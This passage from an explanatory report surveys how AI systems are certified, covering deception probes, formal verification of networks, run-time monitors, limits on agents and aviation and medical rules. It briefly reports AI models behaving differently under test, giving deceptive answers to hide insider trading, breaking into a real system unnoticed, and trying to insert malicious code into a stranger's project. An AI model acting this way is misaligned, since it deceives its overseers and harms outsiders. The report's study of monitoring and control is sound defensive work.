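That is fairly reassuring about incidents of the kind Anthropic was looking for, but less so about how quickly incidents are noticed, because an agent had broken into a real system and nobody noticed for about seven months. Monitoring also can't support the initial decision to release a model, for the same reason that Waymo's crash record couldn't.

### Studying the inside of the model

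If a model's words and conduct may both change in a test, researchers can look at its internal calculations instead. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers while it writes, on Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the probes on scenarios in which the model gave deceptive answers, for example to hide insider trading. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

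Those are much better results than human reviewers usually achieve. But a service with 10 million conversations a day would get 100,000 false alarms, and the researchers didn't think the method was good enough to be a robust defence. A probe for deception might also miss a model that has reasoned its way into believing its own excuse, as Mythos 5 may have done.

Researchers can also change a model's internal numbers and observe how its behaviour changes. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model misbehaved more often. This is better evidence than comparing runs sorted by what the model wrote, because the researchers caused the change themselves. Repeating the experiment on the newer models in AISI's study would help explain their low scores. However, suppressing one pattern may leave others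 that do the same job, and a probe is itself a learned system whose error rates are measured in tests.

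## What mathematical proof can guarantee

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. To formally verify a neural network, engineers choose a set of inputs, state a property that the outputs should have, and prove that the property holds for every input in the set. They work from the network's parameters instead of observing test runs, so the result holds even if the network can detect tests and behave differently during them.

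### A network small enough to check by hand

Many neural networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Suppose a tiny network sets a car's brake from two inputs, the car's speed x₁ and the closeness of an obstacle x₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

brake = h₁ − h₂

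A negative result would make the car accelerate, so its engineers want to prove that the result is never negative. They can't try every input, because there are infinitely many. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the whole range of inputs through the network one step at a time:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
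3. The brake therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

This proves that the brake never exceeds 2, but it doesn't rule out −1. In fact the brake can't reach −1, because h₁ is 0 only when the car is stationary and h₂ is 1 only when it is at full speed. Interval bounds ignore this connection, so they can fail to prove some true claims, but anything they do prove is true. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this kind "can make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

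The engineers can finish the proof by splitting it into two cases. If x₁ is no greater than x₂, then h₂ is 0 and the brake is x₁ + x₂, which can't be negative. If x₁ is greater, the brake is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which can't be negative either. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a proof for a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Aircraft that avoid each other

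The classic example of proving properties of a neural network is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs, such as the speed and course of the two aircraft, and advises the unmanned aircraft either to turn or to carry on because it is clear of conflict.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks, including that they always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do if it is close and on a collision course. Earlier tools could handle only about 10 to 20 ReLUs.

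The program searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. It starts with a trial solution that may violate some of the ReLU equations, then repairs the violations one by one. It splits a ReLU into two cases only when the repairs aren't enough, so it can ignore many of the ReLUs. Showing that no counterexample exists proves the property. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

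### The 2026 competition

The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs have now settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu questions, within a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, answered many in about two seconds each. It splits problems into cases and computes tighter bounds than the simple intervals above.

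This speed is a big advantage when a developer retrains a network, because the old proofs no longer apply. A computer can attempt new ones in minutes, whereas Waymo would need about 16 months of driving to compare a new release's death rate with that of human drivers.

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the other networks. A question counts as settled if the program either proved the property or found a counterexample.

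| Network | Parameters | Property | Questions settled | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice throughout a range of flight conditions | 186 of 186 | Up to 116 seconds |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same label for reworded sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 | Up to 20 seconds |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to an image | 123 of 200 | Up to 100 seconds |
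| Image classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | Same label after small changes to an image | 177 of 200 | Up to 100 seconds |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 | 9 seconds to 18 minutes |

The 18 proofs in the last row are impressive, but each covers only small changes to a single photograph. A proof about one photograph of a dog doesn't cover another taken a second later from a different angle. The ACAS Xu proofs are more useful to a certifier because they cover whole ranges of flight conditions. This is feasible partly because those networks have only five inputs, while VGGNet-16 has about 150,000.

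The programs that produce the proofs also have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 such answers.

Some mistakes by verification programs would be hard to notice. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer questions, in about a second each, while the overall winner ran out of time on 77. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but a faulty program that always answered "proved" could get the same score, because the designers of this set had removed images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would show whether results like ACT's are correct.

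Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers treat computer arithmetic as exact, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may fail on a real chip.

### Language models

Language models are far larger than these networks. Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the deception-probe experiment, has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGGNet-16 and more than 900,000 times as many as the larger of the two small vision transformers, whose design is closer to Llama's. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) reports that formal verifiers still work only on small networks, but predicts that they will eventually prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

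It is also hard to specify what to prove. An engineer can define "close and on a collision course" with a few numbers, but nobody has a mathematical definition that covers every request for help with a bioweapon. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores formal language theory as a better starting point, but this work is at an early stage.

The sentence classifier in the table shows how far current methods are from verifying a chatbot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then uses them to classify the sentence, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all their numbers, and checked whether the classifier gave every point in the box the right label. It did for 418 boxes and did not for 662. But a box can contain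 points that match no real sentence, and a rewording nobody thought of can fall outside it. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

### Rice's theorem

Larger computers and better methods may overcome the problem of size. Some researchers claim that Rice's theorem, from 1953, also presents an obstacle in principle. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single checker can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

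The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually finish or run forever. (If such a program existed, somebody could write a program that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite.) Now suppose a company sells a checker that can determine whether any given program will ever order a missile launch.

1. Take any program A and an input for it.
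2. Write a program B that first simulates A on that input and ignores the result. If the simulation finishes, B orders a launch.
3. B orders a launch if A finishes, and never does if A runs forever.
4. Give B to the checker. Its answer reveals whether A finishes.

The checker would therefore do what Turing proved impossible, so it can't exist. The same argument works for other properties if B does something else instead of ordering a launch. If a program that runs forever already has the property, B has to end with behaviour that lacks it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the general version and uses the theorem to argue that nobody can verify the alignment of a general AI.

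The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also cautions. If A just prints "hello" and stops, anyone can see that B will order a launch. A checker can also handle every program if it may answer "don't know", as interval bounds in effect do. A regulator could then refuse to approve any program that gets that answer, though this would reject some safe ones.

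The theorem also does not apply to a class of programs simple enough to check. An ACAS Xu network always finishes after the same number of steps, so a computer can settle questions about it, given enough time. The same is true of a language model with a limit on the length of its input and output, but checking one takes too much computation because the number of possible prompts is astronomically large.

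### Claims that advanced AI is unpredictable in principle

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can compute whether a superintelligent program would harm humans. Another undecidable question listed in the paper shows the weakness of this argument. No checker can determine for every program whether it accepts exactly one password, but a programmer can easily write a login program and prove that it accepts only one.

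The paper says that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but that it can't help contain a superintelligence. That would be right if the system had to be free to run any program. An agent that writes and runs its own code comes close to this. But its developer could let it run only code that passes a check, and accept that the check would sometimes reject a harmless program.

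Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, start from the same theorem and argue, more usefully, that developers should build guarantees into a system's architecture instead of trying to check an arbitrary model afterwards. They would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps. That would remove the obstacle Turing found, but it wouldn't be enough to make a system safe, because the system could do a lot of damage before stopping.

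Making a network easier to verify can also make it less accurate. The competition included image classifiers that their developer had trained to be easier to verify. One correctly identified 83.5% of small test images showing ten kinds of object. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and would stay right after any tiny change to the pixels. A network trained for changes four times as large got 57.2% right, with proofs for 35.5%. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of these images right, but without such proofs.

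Chaos sets a different limit, which comes from the physical world rather than the program. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball machine, in which any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk, so nobody, including a superintelligent AI, can predict the ball's path any further. The machine's builder can still be sure that the ball will stay under the glass.

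### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

People may also be unable to predict a system because it is better at its task than they are. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the example of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. A weak player trying to guess Kasparov's next move can only pick the move that the player thinks is best, and would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster. But the player can still confidently expect Kasparov to beat that grandmaster.

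A weak chess player who could predict every one of Kasparov's moves could play as well as Kasparov by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this reasoning to machines and concludes that anyone who builds a superhuman chess program cannot predict its exact moves unaided. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a person of superhuman intelligence. His editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

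Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move he thought unlikely is probably a good one whose merit he missed if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

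Foresight about effects can therefore be much better than foresight about actions. A rule that required operators to predict each action would exclude a system simply for being more skilled than its operators, while a rule about effects could allow it. (In a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves, so a perfect player wouldn't surprise them.)

But a more skilled system is more predictable only in the outcome it is aiming for, and only to people who know what that outcome is. Deep Blue's programmers knew it was trying to win, and its moves affected nothing beyond the board. In the July 2026 incident, the UK testers knew Claude Mythos 5 would try to retrieve the protected data, but they didn't foresee that it would try to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. A rule about effects therefore has to cover side effects as well as the intended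 result.

A rule can still work if it limits actions without requiring anyone to predict them. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its next move, but they could make sure it would be legal. Similarly, a school can guarantee that its purchasing agent never spends more than £200 without approval, even if nobody knows what it will buy.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes extending this kind of guarantee to powerful AI systems. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety, as builders of critical infrastructure do. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification in the world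 model.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. The world model describes how rain and open gates change the water level, and the specification requires the water to stay below the top of the dam. The verifier proves that the AI's decisions keep the water below that level in any storm up to a stated size.

The main objection is that nobody can prove the world model or the specification right, and a proof can be valid even if one of them is wrong. If the model leaves out floating logs, a log could jam a gate and the dam could overflow. If the specification doesn't mention the village downstream, the AI could protect the dam by opening every gate at once, which would flood the village.

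The verification competition included a small example of this problem. Programs had to prove that a network would keep a drone stable, and the best two settled all 80 questions. But a second small network, trained to approximate the drone's motion, stood in for the real drone. The proofs apply to the real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate, and its accuracy has to be established by measurement, with the limits of statistical evidence.

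The proposal still has some use despite this serious objection, because the developer has to write the assumptions down, and an inspector can then compare them with the real dam and look for what is missing. Engineers also know a lot about how water and gates behave. For an agent with open access to the web, the world model would have to predict how strangers respond to emails and what they put on their websites, and nobody knows how to write one accurate enough to support a proof. The approach is therefore much more promising for narrow physical systems than for general-purpose agents.

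### Proofs written by AI

Formal proofs used to require a great deal of expert labour, and AI has made some of that work cheaper. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the competition, settling 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. (Bak is one of the organisers, though they ran every program on hardware of equal cost.)

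Vibecheck made a verifier easier to build, but it did not make it possible to verify much larger networks. It settled 16 of the 18 questions about VGGNet-16 and just over half of those about the small vision transformers, slightly fewer than the winner in each case.

AI can help more with ordinary software, where a model can write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. Nobody has to trust the model, because a separate proof checker can reject a bad proof. But a person still has to check the specification. If a company asks an agent to write a payment program and prove it safe, the agent could return a valid proof that the program never pays a negative amount, even if the program sends every payment to the wrong account.

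## Operating limits, monitors and control of changes

When engineers can't prove anything useful about a large neural network, they can sometimes prove something about a small program that stands between the network and the machine it controls. The network proposes an action, and the program determines whether the machine carries it out. The network remains as hard to predict, but people can predict that the machine will stay within certain bounds. Engineers call this run-time assurance because the program checks actions while the system runs.

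### A monitor and a fallback

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

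Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce the method. The system didn't need to know why the pilot was diving, and it would have done the same if a neural network had been flying. A primary controller (the pilot or the network) chooses a command. A monitor predicts where that command will lead, and a simple backup controller takes over if the result would be unsafe. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which in words is:

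command used = the primary controller's command, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise the backup's command

Some monitors adjust a command instead of replacing it. If the network outputs a steering command of 10 degrees and anything over 7 degrees would be unsafe, the monitor reduces it to 7 degrees.

A system is safe only while it can still avoid an accident. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but braking can't prevent a crash. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent one. To find the latest safe moment to switch, engineers need to know about the brakes, tyres and speed, but not about the network.

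Hobbs and colleagues point out that making the primary controller more complex doesn't make the monitor harder to verify, and that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they change the primary controller. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller even when there is a monitor.

Suppose, for illustration, that a network brings an aircraft to the boundary once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup fail on one in a million of those occasions. The aircraft then crosses the boundary about once in a billion hours, which is aviation's target for catastrophic failures. By the rule of three, about 3,000 flight hours without reaching the boundary would support the network's rate. About 3 million simulated interventions, all successful, would support the failure rate of the monitor and backup. This is far easier than flying the 3 billion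 hours needed to test the combined rate directly. But the estimate no longer holds if a retrained network reaches the boundary once an hour. The aircraft then misses the target by a factor of 1,000, even though the monitor is unchanged and the proof about it is still valid.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the network and the monitor fail independently. If both use the same altitude sensor, a single fault could send the aircraft too low and prevent the monitor from detecting that the ground is close. The guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds if the aircraft differs significantly from the model. Engineers can allow for some error by moving the boundary further from danger, but then the backup takes over more often.

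### A following distance that a car can calculate

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of driving rules that a monitor can check. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and called the rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The best-known rule gives the minimum gap, d, between a car and the one in front:

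d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b₁) − v_f²/(2b₂)

- vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, and v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b₁ is the weakest braking the rear car will then apply.
- b₂ is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

The formula assumes the worst case within those values. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes gently. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b₁ = 4 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s².

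| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel before it responds | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance, from 21 m/s | 21² ÷ (2 × 4) | 55.1 m |
| Minus the front car's stopping distance | 20² ÷ (2 × 8) | −25.0 m |
| Minimum gap, d | | 40.4 m |

A monitor needs only the gap and the two speeds to apply this rule. A learned planner can choose the route, the lane and the speed, but the car has to brake when the gap shrinks to 40.4 metres, whatever the planner outputs.

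*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, checked with a theorem-proving program, that cars following its model don't collide with the car ahead. It also turns the model into code for a simulator, with monitors that report where the simulated cars depart from the model. Those reports are needed because the proof covers only the model. A car that keeps exactly the required gap can still crash if real cars break one of the model's assumptions.

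| Assumption that fails | What happens from a gap of 40.4 m |
|---|---|
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | The rear car hits it at 23 km/h |
| The rear car manages only 3 m/s² on a wet road | The rear car hits it at 38 km/h |
| The front car hits a parked lorry and stops instantly | The rear car hits it at 51 km/h |
| The rear car doesn't detect the front car, which brakes to a stop | The rear car hits it at 72 km/h |

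The last row is the most worrying for a learned system. The formula is simple, but the gap it uses may come from a learned recogniser, and the formula can't correct for a car or pedestrian that the recogniser missed. A monitor is more trustworthy if it uses a cruder input, such as a radar reading that a solid object is 40 metres ahead, because it doesn't depend on identifying the object.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as rules that would lead to zero accidents if every car followed them. That guarantee is much weaker on a road full of human drivers. A car can protect itself against more of their mistakes by keeping a longer gap, but the road then carries less traffic. If cars 4.5 metres long follow each other at the 40.4-metre minimum, a lane carries about 1,600 of them an hour. Allowing for a front car that stops instantly raises the gap to 65.4 metres and reduces the flow to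 about 1,030 cars an hour. Neither gap is clearly the correct one, but a regulator can see the choice of b₂ and dispute it, which is impossible with a number hidden in a neural network.

### Limits on place, time, targets and money

Limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate, a car's operational design domain and a purchasing agent's spending cap all work the same way. They rule out some of the possible consequences of the learned part's mistakes without making that part more accurate.

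| Field | Typical limits | What they make easier to predict | What must work for the limits to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Area, duration, types of target, number of attacks | How many mistaken strikes are possible, and where | Navigation, a clock, a counter and a target recogniser |
| Vehicles | Mapped roads, top speed, weather | Which hazards the car meets, and how hard it can hit them | Positioning, speed control and a way to detect bad weather |
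| AI agents | Spending, approved suppliers, access to files and accounts | How much money or data a mistake can cost | A bank or server that refuses anything outside the limits |

Limits in the same row can deserve very different amounts of trust. A clock can end a weapon's mission after 30 minutes, and a counter can stop it after two shots, even if the weapon recognises targets badly. An instruction to attack only tanks is only as reliable as the software that tells tanks from tractors, whose mistakes the limit is supposed to contain. A certifier should rely heavily on the clock and the counter, and much less on the list of targets.

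When a limit doesn't depend on the learned part of a system, people can calculate the worst case without knowing how often that part makes mistakes. A school whose bank caps its purchasing agent at £1,000 a month can lose at most £1,000 a month through the agent's payments, even if every order is wrong. A cap on each order isn't enough by itself, because 50 orders of £199 come to £9,950. A spending cap also doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. If the agent can send email, it could send pupils' names to a supplier without spending anything, so the school needs a separate limit on which files the agent can read.

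Some limits depend on a whole sequence of actions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier monitors mainly check whether a vehicle's next manoeuvre is safe, for example whether it will hit anything. The framework also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and finish within its remaining budget. If the school has £400 left and needs £300 for exam paper at the end of the month, a £150 order is under the £200 cap but leaves too little for the paper. Like the car heading for the wall, the school hasn't broken any limit yet, but it can no longer avoid the problem.

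The fallback also needs checking in every situation where it might take over. An F-16 can nearly always fall back on climbing. An agent's usual fallback is to stop and ask, which is fine for most purchases. But an agent that cancels the school's old insurance and then stops before buying the new policy leaves the school uninsured. Cruise's robotaxi also did its worst harm while carrying out a standard fallback.

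### How much work an agent can do inside the limits

How well an approval limit works depends mostly on how the work and its risks are distributed. Suppose the school places 1,000 orders a year, of which 900 cost an average of £60 and 100 cost an average of £960. If all the small orders are under £200 and all the large ones are over it, a £200 approval limit lets the agent place 90% of the orders alone while controlling only 36% of the spending. The office manager has about two orders a week to approve, few enough to read properly. The limit works well here because most of the orders are cheap, routine and easy to return.

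Limits like these restrict little of the work when the failures cluster in a small part that people can identify beforehand, as many did in the GPT-3 data-cleaning experiment.

Limits reduce an agent's usefulness much more when its task requires steps that nobody has planned. Suppose the school asks an agent to find out why its website keeps crashing. The agent may need to read unfamiliar error messages and run commands that nobody thought to list. If the list of permitted commands is short enough for an inspector to check, it may not contain the command that fixes the fault.

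One solution is to limit the agent's effects but not its methods. The agent can make any change to a copy of the website that has no connection to the live site or the internet, and the school can test the repaired copy before using it. The inspector then has to check only the barrier around the copy and the tests of the repaired site. The barrier has to actually isolate the agent, unlike the one in Anthropic's misconfigured security tests.

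A lot of programming, data analysis and drafting could be done inside such a barrier, but negotiating with a supplier can't, because it requires affecting somebody outside. A school could restrict the agent to approved suppliers and standard messages, but the task would then be closer to filling in an order form. So an agent that runs errands across a person's email, bank account and calendar is probably the hardest kind to certify this way, because most of its usefulness comes from its access to them.

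Developers also face commercial pressure to loosen limits, because customers notice when a limit blocks a harmless action but not when it prevents an accident. Uber's one-second delay on emergency braking was a concession to this pressure. A regulator that certifies a system based on its limits should therefore require the developer to report any later change to them, including a change to the monitor's sensitivity.

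### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation has gone further than most fields in setting out what evidence people need before they can rely on a learned component. Engineers assign each piece of aircraft software a level based on how bad its failure could be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety).

Conventional software checks work badly on neural networks. Engineers normally measure how much of a program's code their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that a single test exercises every neuron in a network to some degree, so a developer could report 100% coverage after one test. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead asks for "learning assurance". The developer has to show that the training data represents the conditions in which the aircraft will use the network, measure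 performance on separate data, and quantify how well the network handles new inputs.

EASA has not finished its rules. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are still jointly writing the industry standard meant to support those rules, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA special condition | Final since April 2022, for use case by case | Learned systems that assist people |
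| EASA's first proposed AI rules | Comments closed in March; EASA still had to respond in September | Systems that assist people or cooperate with them |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Proposed in June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation" |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due for publication on 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning before use, up to level C |

EASA wrote the special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after companies proposed putting neural networks in aircraft before any general rules existed. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that a second proposal will apply the proposed general requirements to particular parts of aviation. The third concept paper covers operations in which the human is remote or absent, but it is guidance and does not grant approval by itself.

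The target date for the joint standard has slipped repeatedly. An older EUROCAE page gave December 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), moved it to June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives the current target and also lists a report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

Under the draft standard, a developer can't use the process at all if a failure would put the component at level A or B. EASA has taken the same position for its first approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a company can't get an easier level just by making the network a small part of a larger system. The committee says it set the cap because the technology is new, but the amount of testing required also supports it. On large airliners, regulators generally want failures with "major" effects, which correspond to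 level C, to happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing that takes about 300,000 hours without such a failure, which a simulator might provide, unlike the 3 billion needed for catastrophic failures.

The FAA works from individual applications. Its clearest example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude and replaces a slower conventional program. Collins gave the FAA the network's design and operating limits, its training data and process, and its test results, and the two agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to take the advice. A bad recommendation will usually waste fuel rather than endanger anyone, so the case shows that a regulator can accept a neural network but provides little evidence about one that flies the aircraft.

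The FAA also worries that the joint standard focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished network. The agency wants measurements such as the network's expected error and how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly. Both kinds of evidence are necessary, because a careful team can still produce a bad network and no practical set of measurements can rule out the rarest failures.

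In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected Europe to certify systems that warn of runway overruns first, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected formal approvals by the end of 2025. In September 2026, EASA (2026) described its guidance, research and proposed rules to Asian and Pacific regulators without naming an approved product. It also told them that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and the Patriot crews and Anthropic's testers would agree. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, says it is still unclear how to certify such systems with confidence.

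EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments", according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers have to retrain a network offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented process. The FAA likewise will begin by approving only "learned" AI, which no longer changes, and not "learning" AI, which does. The draft standard also excludes learning in service.

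### Changing a certified system

Freezing a system keeps it the same as the tested version. Freezing only the network's weights isn't enough, because the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. Under EASA's guidance, a company that changes the hardware or software running the network has to work out which evidence it needs to redo, and the old approval doesn't automatically carry over.

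But a frozen system also keeps its faults. If every improvement needs a full new approval, a developer may leave a known weakness in place for months, or batch many changes into one release, which makes it harder to find the one that caused a problem.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial solution for medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer that wants to modify a device significantly has to apply again, as the consultancy McDermott+ explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for certain changes in advance. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current version. A plan has three parts:

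1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them.
3. An assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device. After that, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Its plan might allow retraining on pictures from new phone cameras, provided each new version finds at least 95% of the cancers in a set of test photographs. The FDA knows what future versions are for and which test they will have passed, even though it doesn't know how they will work internally. If the company wanted the software to diagnose a different disease, it would have to apply again.

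How much protection a plan gives depends on the details of the test. A company that retrains every month gets many chances to pass by luck, and reusing the same photographs makes this worse because developers gradually learn what passes. A rule that each version may be at most one percentage point worse than the last is also risky, because ten updates could make the system ten points worse. Comparing each version with the original, on fresh photographs, avoids both problems.

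The same approach could help with weapons, where states haven't agreed on when a retrained targeting model needs a new legal review. At the first review, a state could write down which changes it expects, which tests a changed model must pass, and which changes would require another legal review. Other states still wouldn't see the results, but the state's own reviewers would have a rule that was set before anyone was in a hurry to deploy the update.

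A plan for an AI agent would have to cover more than the model. The developer can change the agent's instructions, add a tool or raise its spending limit, and each change can alter what the agent does even if the model stays the same. A company that rents the model from a provider also needs a promise that the provider won't replace it without warning. Even if the company freezes everything it controls, strangers can rewrite the websites the agent reads at any time. The company can't include those changes in a plan, so it has to keep testing the frozen agent against the current web.
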